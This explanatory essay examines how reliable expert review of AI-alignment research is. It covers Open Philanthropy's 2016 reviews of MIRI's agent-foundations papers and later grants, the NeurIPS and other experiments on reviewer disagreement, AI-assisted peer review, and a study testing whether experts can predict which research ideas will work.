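Two of the four advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four written results. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight anonymous reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, although its list of who reviewed what adds up to only seven external reviews. None of the anonymous reviewers saw logical induction, which MIRI wanted to keep confidential at the time. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, reviewed it after MIRI presented it to them. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

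The outside reviewers and the advisers answered different questions. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reproduces an email from Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explaining the plan. Outsiders would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved our understanding of reasoning with limited computation, but not whether they made AI safer. The advisers would judge how much progress the papers made on MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda, and how much more work of this kind would help with AI risk. This division was sensible because a computer scientist can assess a theorem about forecasting without having a view on whether AI is dangerous.

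### What the reviewers found

The paper on self-reference, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did best. A program that installs a new version of itself only after proving it safe must rely on a proof system much like its own, because the new version must be able to check its own successor in the same way. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, but a stronger system can prove the consistency of a slightly weaker one. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented this idea in HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs. A program that assumes that n infinite sets of a certain enormous size exist can approve a successor that assumes n − 1 of them, which can approve one that assumes n − 2, and so on.

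In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer called Fallenstein and Kumar's work an "important milestone" and guessed that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that they had not tried the method on a real self-updating program.

The advisers were less enthusiastic about the paper's relevance to AI safety. One thought it about as promising as other safety research. The other said it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than usual for safety. They expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb rather than reason mainly by proving theorems.

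*Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three co-authors, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs. Its estimates satisfy certain logical constraints; for example, the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims cannot add up to more than 1. An external reviewer thought the theorems were correct but doubted that they were useful. The algorithm is extremely slow, and someone who stops it early probably cannot tell how close its estimate is to the final one. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, and that even a very slow one was progress because the existing ideal methods could not be computed at all.

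Another external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but thought the paper's importance was largely subjective. The reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not. Soares agreed that the lack of such examples was a weakness.

The third published paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, is about a forecaster who can consult a set of experts but learns the outcomes later and later, as happens when predicting the results of ever longer computations. Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor showed that no method can always do as well as whichever expert turns out to have been best. But if one expert always makes the best forecast that the available information allows, their algorithm eventually does as well as that expert.

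The two external reviewers of this paper disagreed about how hard its results were to derive. One thought a postdoc or junior professor could reproduce them in a couple of weeks but would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. One reviewer also knew of no earlier work on unbounded delays, while the other cited a 2013 theorem that allows for them.

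Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the theorem-prover paper and Kosoy's draft, which received very mixed reviews. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing AI risk. They thought the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its own low opinion of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative.

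The comparison to a graduate student annoyed some of MIRI's supporters. One researcher, who donated to MIRI that winter, argued that much of the achievement was in stating vague problems precisely, and that the solutions might be easy after that. One of the advisers replied that the reviewers had considered whether MIRI's definitions suited the problems that motivated them, and that several thought they did not. The published reports support the adviser, since the main complaint about *Inductive Coherence* was that nobody had explained why its properties were the right ones.

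Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but said one could argue for any annual amount from zero to $1.5 million. It funded MIRI mostly for reasons other than the papers. MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early, few others were working on it, and the reviewers might be wrong. Open Philanthropy also noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

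### The gaps in a proof

The most useful criticism was about the proof of the main theorem in the online-learning paper. An external reviewer found several problems in Lemma 7, which the proof depends on, and said that because of them the results had not been shown to be valid.

One of these problems, according to the reviewer, was that the proof applied a bound for fixed thresholds to a random one. For example, the chance of rolling at least 5 on a die is one in three, and similar calculations work for any number chosen in advance. But the chance of rolling at least as high as the number you roll is 100%, because the threshold depends on the roll. The reviewer suggested a repair and suspected that the whole proof could be fixed with considerable effort.

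Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote clarifications, which MIRI added to the preprint. Soares said the clarifications confirmed two facts the reviewer had questioned, but his reply did not mention the random threshold. The published reviews do not include a check of the revised proof, so they do not show whether the outside reviewer thought MIRI had fixed the gaps found in the original.

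According to Soares, the same reviewer also made a mistake. The reviewer asked why the paper did not use a standard algorithm that gives more weight to experts who have done well so far. Soares answered that the paper includes an example designed to make that algorithm fail. Someone tosses a fair coin and repeats the result many times, but the forecaster sees none of the repeats until the end of the run. After a long run of heads, the algorithm favors the expert who always says heads, although the next toss is still fair. Readers can check both the reviewer's criticism and Soares's reply, but they have little way to check a complaint that a problem is uninteresting.

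### How well Soares predicted the verdicts

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares how likely the reviewers were to find each paper good, bad or "meh". Soares warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers. The table compares his forecasts for the external reviewers with their reviews.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What external reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviews, neither impressed |
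| Online learning | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two negative reviews, one finding gaps in the proof |
| Kosoy's draft | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed, not published |
| Theorem prover | 10% | 65% | 25% | One review, strongly positive |

Soares was roughly right about the overall reception. His forecasts imply about 0.7 favourable reviews among the five that Open Philanthropy published (0.10 + 2 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.08), and one was favourable. He also foresaw some of what the reviewers wrote. For *Inductive Coherence*, he expected them to find the mathematics correct but the purpose and applications unclear.

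Soares was less successful at predicting which paper reviewers would like. He gave the theorem-prover paper only a 10% chance of the good review it received, and thought some readers would dismiss it as an attempt to do what Gödel had proved impossible. One wrong guess at 10% does not show that he is a bad forecaster. He also said he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws in any of the papers, and a reviewer then found gaps in a proof he had co-written. The gaps matter more than the wrong guess because he had been confident about the part of the work that outsiders could check best.

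### Whether the forecast excuses the reviews

MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If this is right, a lukewarm review says little about the research. Let p be the probability of substantial progress before anyone reads the reviews, a the chance of a lukewarm review if there was progress, and b the chance if there was none. After a lukewarm review, the probability of progress is

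pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance MIRI had made progress, and that the chance of a lukewarm review is 80% if it had and 85% if it had not. A lukewarm review then lowers the probability of progress only to about 48%. If reviewers could recognise progress better, so that the 80% fell to 30% and the 85% stayed the same, a lukewarm review would lower the probability to 26%. Soares forecast how reviewers would respond, but he did not give separate forecasts for whether MIRI had made progress or not, so we cannot use his numbers to determine how much the reviews should count.

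The argument also makes favourable reviews weaker evidence. If every review is either lukewarm or favourable, reviewers in the first example would give favourable reviews 20% of the time when there was real progress and 15% of the time when there was none. A favourable review would raise the probability of progress from 50% to only 57%, compared with 82% in the second example. MIRI could not consistently dismiss lukewarm reviews on this ground and treat praise from similar reviewers as strong evidence.

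MIRI made the prediction in advance, so it was not an excuse invented after bad news. But an author who knew the work was weak would make the same prediction. If the explanation has no limits, any group could also use it to dismiss critics, by saying that they had not talked to the group for long enough and counting only people who came to agree as having understood. One sceptic said that this made MIRI "seem more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

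If the argument is right, reviewers with more background should be more favourable, which can be tested. Christiano's relative optimism fits this, but Dewey remained unconvinced after about 100 hours and many conversations with MIRI's staff. Soares later took some of the blame, explaining that halfway through the process he had found many places where Dewey had understood something quite different from what he meant. This may be true, but if 100 hours with a sympathetic researcher is too little, MIRI needed to say how much would be enough and what outcome would then count against it.

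In 2017 Dewey doubted that poor communication explained most of the verdicts, because the reviewers had generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately and some had praised the theorem-prover paper. He would have expected cruder and more uniformly dismissive reports if the reviewers had simply distrusted outsiders. He did think academic philosophers were undervaluing MIRI's work on decision theory for social reasons. A few philosophers who had studied that work seriously had persuaded him that it was good, but he had no comparable endorsements for the work under review.

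The argument also does not apply to every kind of criticism. A long conversation might change a reviewer's mind about whether logical uncertainty matters, but it would not make an invalid proof step valid. The comments on Lemma 7 therefore still count, however little the reviewer knew about MIRI's aims.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also writing before the reviews, gave a different reason to expect that reviewers would be unimpressed. He thought that techniques people could use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores. Such a core might take three paragraphs to explain, and any reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject. On this view, the reviewers' admiration for the theorem-prover paper was only weak evidence of its value.

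This is partly right, because a good definition often looks obvious afterwards. But many ideas that look obvious really are obvious, so a funder cannot use obviousness to identify the valuable ones. A better test would be whether other people had tried and failed to find the idea, or whether they later built on it.

### Two papers that belonged together

MIRI's best argument against the reviewers was about what the papers led to. Soares had regarded *Inductive Coherence* and the online-learning paper as a single result. The first describes how to respect logical relationships between statements, and the second how to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simplest methods for doing these two things were incompatible. Open Philanthropy had the papers reviewed separately, which partly hid this incompatibility.

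MIRI (2016) said the two papers had led directly to logical induction, so it was more confident than the reviewers that the papers were important steps. *Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues posted that September, describes a hypothetical market in contracts that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true. A contract's price serves as the statement's probability. The prices are acceptable if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

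This one condition covers both earlier aims. If a contract on a statement and a contract on its opposite together cost $1.10, a trader can sell both and gain 10 cents whichever is true. So the prices must come to be consistent with logic. Suppose also that a tenth of the digits of π are 7 and that no efficient method predicts which. If the market kept charging 20 cents for each contract on a 7, a trader could sell them all and gain an average of 10 cents each. So the prices must also come to reflect how often 7 appears.

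An external reviewer of the online-learning paper wrote that its methods and results would not lead to significant future work. If MIRI's account is right, they had already done so, since the unpublished result was on Open Philanthropy's list when it commissioned the reviews. An adviser who read *Inductive Coherence* came closer to seeing where the work might lead. This adviser had also read MIRI's blog post about the two papers, and thought the difficulty of reconciling them might be more interesting than the paper itself. That supports MIRI's claim that context mattered, although the adviser got that context from a page of explanation rather than months of conversation.

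### One favourable review and $3.75 million

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was two and a half times the previous rate. In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI called this by far the largest contribution it had received.

Open Philanthropy said it raised the grant sooner than expected largely for two reasons. It had made other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded in the field as outstanding. Before that, it had found nobody of that standing who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work.

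The other evidence had changed less, and the technical advisers' opinions on balance still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder looking for rare successes can reasonably give more weight to its most enthusiastic expert's opinion than to the average opinion. An idea with a 10% chance of being worth 100 times its cost is a good bet, even though nine in ten experts may correctly doubt that it will succeed.

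One expert's enthusiasm is weaker evidence the more experts the funder asked. Suppose each expert has a 10% chance of becoming excited about a worthless idea. If Open Philanthropy consulted ten experts independently, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one became excited. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had approached, so outsiders cannot adjust for this.

Outsiders cannot read Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's work. When a philosopher of science who studies research funding asked for its criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. In 2018 the philosopher publicly objected that a single reviewer may be biased or miss something, and that Open Philanthropy had neither used a panel nor invited other groups to compete for the money. The full paper on logical induction had also not appeared in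 a journal.

Defenders answered that Open Philanthropy deliberately lets individuals make risky bets, and that a panel of experts on such a new subject might not exist. Another commenter pointed out that conferences matter more than journals in computer science, and that parts of the paper had appeared in 2017 at TARK, a respectable conference on reasoning about knowledge. These replies address the complaints about method and publication better than the one about secrecy. Open Philanthropy had published nine anonymous reviews to explain a $500,000 grant, but none to explain a grant more than seven times as large.

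It is hard to know what the reviewer liked without seeing the review. Open Philanthropy described the review as helping it judge the technical quality of MIRI's research, which was also the external reviewers' main job in 2016. A reader could accept that logical induction was excellent mathematics and still agree with the advisers who doubted that it would make AI safer.

The sceptic who had compared MIRI to a mystical tradition also bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not evaluate MIRI's research more favourably. The sceptic conceded after the 2017 grant, and the winner directed the money to MIRI. The bet concerned only Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research, so its outcome did not establish whether that opinion was correct.

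### What became of the agenda

Open Philanthropy kept increasing its support. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two years, and a grant of $7,703,750 followed in 2020. With the two earlier grants, its general support came to about $14.6 million. But Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that the amount came from a committee's combined judgements. The larger sums are therefore poor evidence that experts thought better of the papers than before.

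Outsiders could no longer review much of MIRI's newer work, because MIRI kept it private by default. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described working on this private technical research and warned that he could not answer many questions about it. MIRI announced in 2020 that this research programme had largely failed, and in 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities.

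Research on agent foundations continued elsewhere. Abram Demski, a co-author of *Inductive Coherence*, later wrote the paper on updateless decision theory that Daniel Herrmann reviewed for ODYSSEY. Kosoy, whose draft had divided the reviewers, developed the learning-theoretic agenda and is now a senior editor of the Alignment Journal.

The advisers' doubts about relevance have held up better than the external reviewer's prediction that the online-learning paper would lead nowhere. The advisers were most confident in their judgement about a future in which deep learning produced transformative AI by 2036, and developers now use deep learning to build the most capable systems. The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to run inside such a system. Soares had never expected developers to use such algorithms directly, but he hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help people understand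 AI systems, as probability theory already does. It is still unclear whether it can do that for trained neural networks.

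## How often reviewers agree about the same paper

The two outside reviewers of MIRI's online-learning paper disagreed about how hard its results were to derive, but one case does not show how common such disagreement is. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, whose organisers have twice sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees.

### Two committees for each paper

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, divided the reviewers into two groups and had both groups review about 170 of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. The conference accepted any of these papers that either group wanted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process and that the groups disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 25.9%. Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%.

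The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling reviewers that a second committee was reviewing the same paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues analysed 882 papers in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). Authors withdrew 118 of these after seeing the first reviews, and the committees decided the other 764 as follows.

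| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

The two committees disagreed on 107 + 96 = 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0%. On average, each accepted 22.7%. If both had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%. The actual disagreement rate was only about a third lower than that.

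The two committees made 401 acceptances, and in 203 of them (50.6%) the other committee rejected the paper. So about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had rerun its review with different people. With committees that accepted papers at random, 77% of the list would have changed.

Measured against chance, the committees agreed no better on what to reject than on what to accept. When one committee rejected a paper, the other did too 85% of the time. That is a much higher rate than for acceptances, but most papers are rejected, so a random committee would have confirmed 77% of rejections.

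The committees agreed least about the top papers. One chose 29 papers for talks or short presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, which is barely better than chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. This suggests that decisions in the NeurIPS position paper track may be more arbitrary than those in the main conference, because the track is far more selective, although nobody has run the experiment there. Talks are also an imperfect comparison, because the chairs chose them partly for their appeal to a broad audience.

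### What the committees disagreed about

Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior committee members both sets of reviews for the 203 disputed papers and received comments on 99 of them. Members called the paper borderline in 48% of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. Disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if two committees are counted as agreeing whenever one of them noted that it had nearly made the opposite decision.

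In some of the more serious disputes, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite verdicts. Anyone who saw only one committee's reviews of those papers would have had no hint that the decision was in doubt.

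The experiment itself may have caused some of the disagreement. Authors had to answer two sets of reviews, and for 50 papers they commented only on the copy with the higher score, which could have pushed the two verdicts further apart.

To find the source of the disagreement in the 2014 scores, Cortes and Lawrence treated each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general strictness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed strictness, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion. They then simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper and found that a second committee would keep a little over 60% of the accepted papers. The real figure was about 50%, but the experiment had so few accepted papers that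 the two figures are statistically compatible. Adding reviewers would make decisions more consistent, though each additional one would help less.

Better-informed reviewers might not agree much more. In a 2021 survey of NeurIPS authors, people who had written several papers together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. They knew the papers at least as well as any reviewer would, so they probably disagreed about what makes a paper good.

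### Whether the scores meant anything later

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with how often the papers had been cited. They found no significant correlation among the 414 accepted papers (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a weak correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

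That conclusion is a little too strong, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and any measure predicts less well within a narrow range. The reviewers' confidence in their own verdicts predicted citations better than their scores did (0.25), perhaps because clearly written papers make reviewers confident and are also easier to build on.

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero did a similar study of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals published 62, and 757 of the rejected manuscripts appeared elsewhere. Papers that reviewers rated more highly generally received more citations later, but the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers. They had accepted only about 8% of the 819 published papers, so even if they had chosen at random, there would have been about a one in three chance that they rejected all 14. Still,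 the result shows that the journals were not especially good at identifying the most influential work.

It is also weak evidence about referees, because editors rejected 12 of the 14 without sending them out for review. Bloom (2014), writing as an editor of *The BMJ*, one of the three journals, made this point in *Peer review and gatekeeping*. She argued that specialists are needed to check whether work is sound, but that editors normally choose what will interest a journal's readers. *The BMJ* also selects papers for their effect on clinical practice rather than for citations.

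Citations would be an even worse guide to untested alignment proposals. Researchers may cite a proposal for years because it is easy to discuss, and may mostly overlook a sound method for a future system until somebody builds that system.

### Agreement in other fields

NeurIPS reviewers are not unusually inconsistent. The average scores of the two 2021 committees had a correlation of 0.586, but averaging hides much of the disagreement between individual reviewers. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) calculated that, with four reviewers per committee, this correlation implies a reliability of about 0.26 for a single reviewer, meaning that roughly a quarter of the variation in individual scores reflects differences between papers and the rest reflects differences between reviewers.

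*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journals, covering 19,443 manuscripts, and found average agreement of 0.34 on a comparable measure. The larger studies reported less agreement, so giving them more weight lowered the average to 0.23. The average was 0.17 for studies that used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree.

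Kappa can be misleading when reviewers give nearly every paper the same recommendation. Suppose two reviewers each recommend 90% of papers and agree on 85% of all papers. Chance alone would make them agree on about 82%, so kappa is only 0.17. Kilem Gwet's alternative statistic estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.82 for the same verdicts. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* used such an alternative for a German medical journal and argued that peer review's reputation for unreliability is partly undeserved. The criticism of kappa is fair, but it does not affect the NeurIPS result that half of the accepted papers would have been different.

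Grant reviewers' task is closer to judging an untested proposal, because the research has not happened yet. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), following the agency's procedure. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in the scores or the written comments, or about how many strengths and weaknesses deserved a given score. However, Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* notes that the NIH had eventually funded all 25. Reviewers would probably have agreed more if the set had included some very weak applications.

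Carnes and Pier (2017) measured how discussion affects agreement between reviewers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before discussing the applications, individual reviewers agreed at 0.08. Afterwards, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The members of each panel had talked one another into a view that another panel would not have reached. A consensus in a forum thread deserves the same caution, because readers see earlier comments and vote totals before they make up their own minds.

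Choosing reviewers who know the subject does not seem to make them agree more. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of more expert reviewers agreed on which applications deserved funding about as often as pairs of less expert reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found that hand-picked subject experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Stable habits of individual reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing a few eccentric reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular application or had no identifiable cause. These results don't show that specialists are less accurate, since two experts may disagree because each has noticed a different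 real flaw.

### Whether reviewers mark down unconventional work

Random disagreement does less harm than a bias that every reviewer shares. A paper with an even chance of acceptance at each of three conferences has a 7 in 8 chance of getting into at least one, if their decisions are independent, but the kind of paper that all reviewers dislike may never get in. For this reason, Cortes and Lawrence suggested that inconsistent errors may be preferable to consistent ones, if reviewers must make errors. Their own conference's 2014 instructions contained a possible source of shared bias, because they required reviewers to consider whether a submission was a complete piece of work "or merely a position paper".

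The most careful test of bias against novelty comes from a medical school's grant competition. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 proposals from a pool of 150. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identities. Highly novel proposals received lower scores, although a small amount of novelty raised them. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, by as much as 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

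Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random, but they could not randomise how novel each proposal was. They tried to rule out other explanations, but acknowledged that very novel research may be less likely to succeed. If so, the low scores for novel proposals were correct. The evidence about how a reviewer's closeness to the field affects scores is stronger because the assignment was random. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more problems in work they understand well, which would make an alignment specialist a harsher judge than an outsider of the same proposal. At MIRI, however, the adviser who knew its subject best was the most favourable.

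Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found a contrary pattern in 2022 in submissions to 49 journals, including *Cell*. Papers were more likely to be accepted if they cited unusual combinations of earlier work, and also if their references were mostly conventional. This suggests that reviewers and editors prefer new ideas in a familiar setting. The study was not randomised, and unusual references are a crude measure of originality. But the result fits Boudreau's finding that modest novelty helps, as well as the example of the shutdown papers, which succeeded by restating an unfamiliar worry in terms that referees already knew.

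### Whether consistency has improved

NeurIPS submissions grew more than fivefold between the conference's 2014 and 2021 reviewing experiments, but the committees agreed more often than chance would predict by about the same margin in both years. These results do not support many researchers' belief that conference reviewing has become more random as submissions have increased.

No conference appears to have published a comparable experiment since. Huang instead estimated how often ICLR committees would disagree, using public scores on 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025. He separated variation between papers from variation between reviewers, then simulated two committees judging each paper. They disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no reliable trend over the nine years. Among papers judged by only two simulated reviewers, disagreement rose by about 0.6 percentage points a year,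 but roughly two-thirds of that rise came from changes in which papers their authors withdrew.

Huang's method probably makes reviewers look more consistent than they are. The data contain only the final scores, which reviewers could change after seeing one another's reviews and the authors' replies, and the model wrongly attributes some of the resulting agreement to the quality of the papers. For 2021, it predicts that committees of four would disagree on 21.9% of papers, but the NeurIPS committees disagreed on 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers. The estimates are better evidence that the disagreement rate hasn't changed dramatically than of its exact value.

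### AI reviewers

Huang cites an estimate that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. ICML responded in 2026 with two policies. One bans language models, and the other lets reviewers use them to understand papers and polish prose but not to form judgements. ICML assigned papers to the policies based on the preferences of authors and reviewers.

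The AAAI conference gave an official AI review to all 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the reviews took less than a day to generate and cost under $1 each. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer. Authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred them to human reviews on six of nine criteria, most of all for finding technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more than human reviews did and contained more technical mistakes. Their most frequent complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly.

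Biswas and colleagues also ran a version of the test that Bowkis and colleagues recommend, with AI reviewers in place of people. They used a language model to plant 783 errors in copies of published papers. The AI reviewer found 64% of them, while a model given a single simple prompt found 43%. The AI reviewer found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of the errors about a paper's significance. The 76% figure is encouraging for proposals with theorems. But one AI system planted the errors and another judged whether the review had found them, so the test may have favoured errors that AI systems notice easily.

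AI reviewers can be very consistent. *APRES* (2026) describes an experiment in which committees of language models disagreed with one another less often than the NeurIPS committees had. Models from the same family agreed most. They may share blind spots as well as good judgement, so the lower rate of disagreement does not show that their verdicts were better. In a small trial by Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, the strongest models' ratings matched human ratings about as closely as human ratings matched each other. The Alignment Journal, which described the trial in a survey of AI reviewing tools, stressed that these results were very preliminary.

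AI systems may be more useful for improving human reviews. According to the same survey, ICLR ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which an AI system privately suggested improvements to more than 20,000 reviews, for example when a comment was vague or the paper had already answered it. Reviewers revised 27% of these reviews, and evaluators who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The survey does not mention any effect on how often reviewers agreed.

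### What carries over to alignment papers

Nobody appears to have measured how often reviewers agree about untested alignment papers. The 2016 MIRI reviews included only two papers with two published outside reviews each, far too few to estimate a rate.

The safest lesson to carry over is that one small panel's verdict is weak evidence. If a single reviewer has reliability r, the average of n reviewers has reliability

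nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If two reviewers' scores for the same paper correlate at 0.26, as at NeurIPS, the average of two reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.41, and the average of three has a reliability of 0.51. It would take nine reviewers to pass 0.75, which researchers who study grant review commonly regard as good. The Alignment Journal wanted nine reviewers for its first four papers combined. Its reviewers may well agree more closely than those at NeurIPS, since it pays them to read closely, but it has no figures on this yet.

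These rates may not carry over to alignment papers, which differ from ordinary machine learning papers in ways that could raise or lower agreement. Two competent mathematicians should usually agree about whether a proof is valid once one of them has pointed out a gap. They have less to go on when they judge whether the proof's assumptions matter, and the Alignment Journal notes that alignment research has few settled conventions about method. But reviewers do not always disagree more in subjects without experiments. Hesselberg and colleagues cite an Austrian study of 23,414 grant ratings in which reviewers were more consistent in the humanities than in the biosciences.

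High agreement could also be misleading in a field with rival camps. Suppose a plan would fail if a sharp left turn occurred. Three reviewers who expect one will probably agree to reject the plan, while three who consider one unlikely might agree to accept it. Each panel would look reliable, as the NIH panels did after discussion, but the verdict would depend on which panel the editor chose. An experiment on alignment papers would therefore need to draw both panels from the whole range of opinion and keep them from conferring.

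Such a test would also need many papers. If two panels disagreed on a quarter of 30 papers, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 40%, which includes the 35% expected from random choices at the NeurIPS acceptance rate. With 300 papers, the range would be 20% to 30%. The Alignment Journal will not have that many submissions for years, but an organiser could start now with old preprints and forum posts, using reviewers who have not read them.

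## Whether experts can tell in advance which ideas will work

Nobody can yet check reviewers' verdicts on theories about future AI systems against outcomes, but researchers can do this for ideas that take weeks to test. They collect experts' opinions before running the experiments. The results are also relevant to Jan Leike's claim that judging research is easier than producing it.

### Forty-three ideas carried out

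For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics that included safety, bias and mathematics. Human experts had written 19 of them, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Other experts had scored the ideas in an earlier study, before any results existed.

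The researchers chose topics they knew, and Si and colleagues then assigned them ideas at random. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details such as the datasets but not the method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing whether each idea came from a person or an AI. The table gives the average scores, from 1 to 10, before and after the experiments.

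| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, reviewers scored the AI-written ideas higher than the human ones on all four measures. Afterward, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ones on all four. Their effectiveness score fell by almost two points, while that of the human ideas barely changed. With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

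Reviewers could not tell which of the human ideas would work, even though the average for those ideas stayed steady. The correlation between predicted and final effectiveness was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. For overall scores, it was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. The AI ideas that most excited the first reviewers tended to excite the later ones less (a correlation of −0.32).

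These correlations are imprecise. With 19 human ideas, a measured correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true value between about −0.4 and 0.5. Inconsistent reviewing also pulls correlations towards zero. If the average scores before and after each had a reliability of 0.5, even reviewers whose underlying opinions predicted the results perfectly would show a correlation of only about 0.5. The study therefore does not show that reviewers are unable to predict which ideas will work. Still, a funder who picked the highest-scoring ideas would have ended up with mostly AI-written ones and gained nothing by it.

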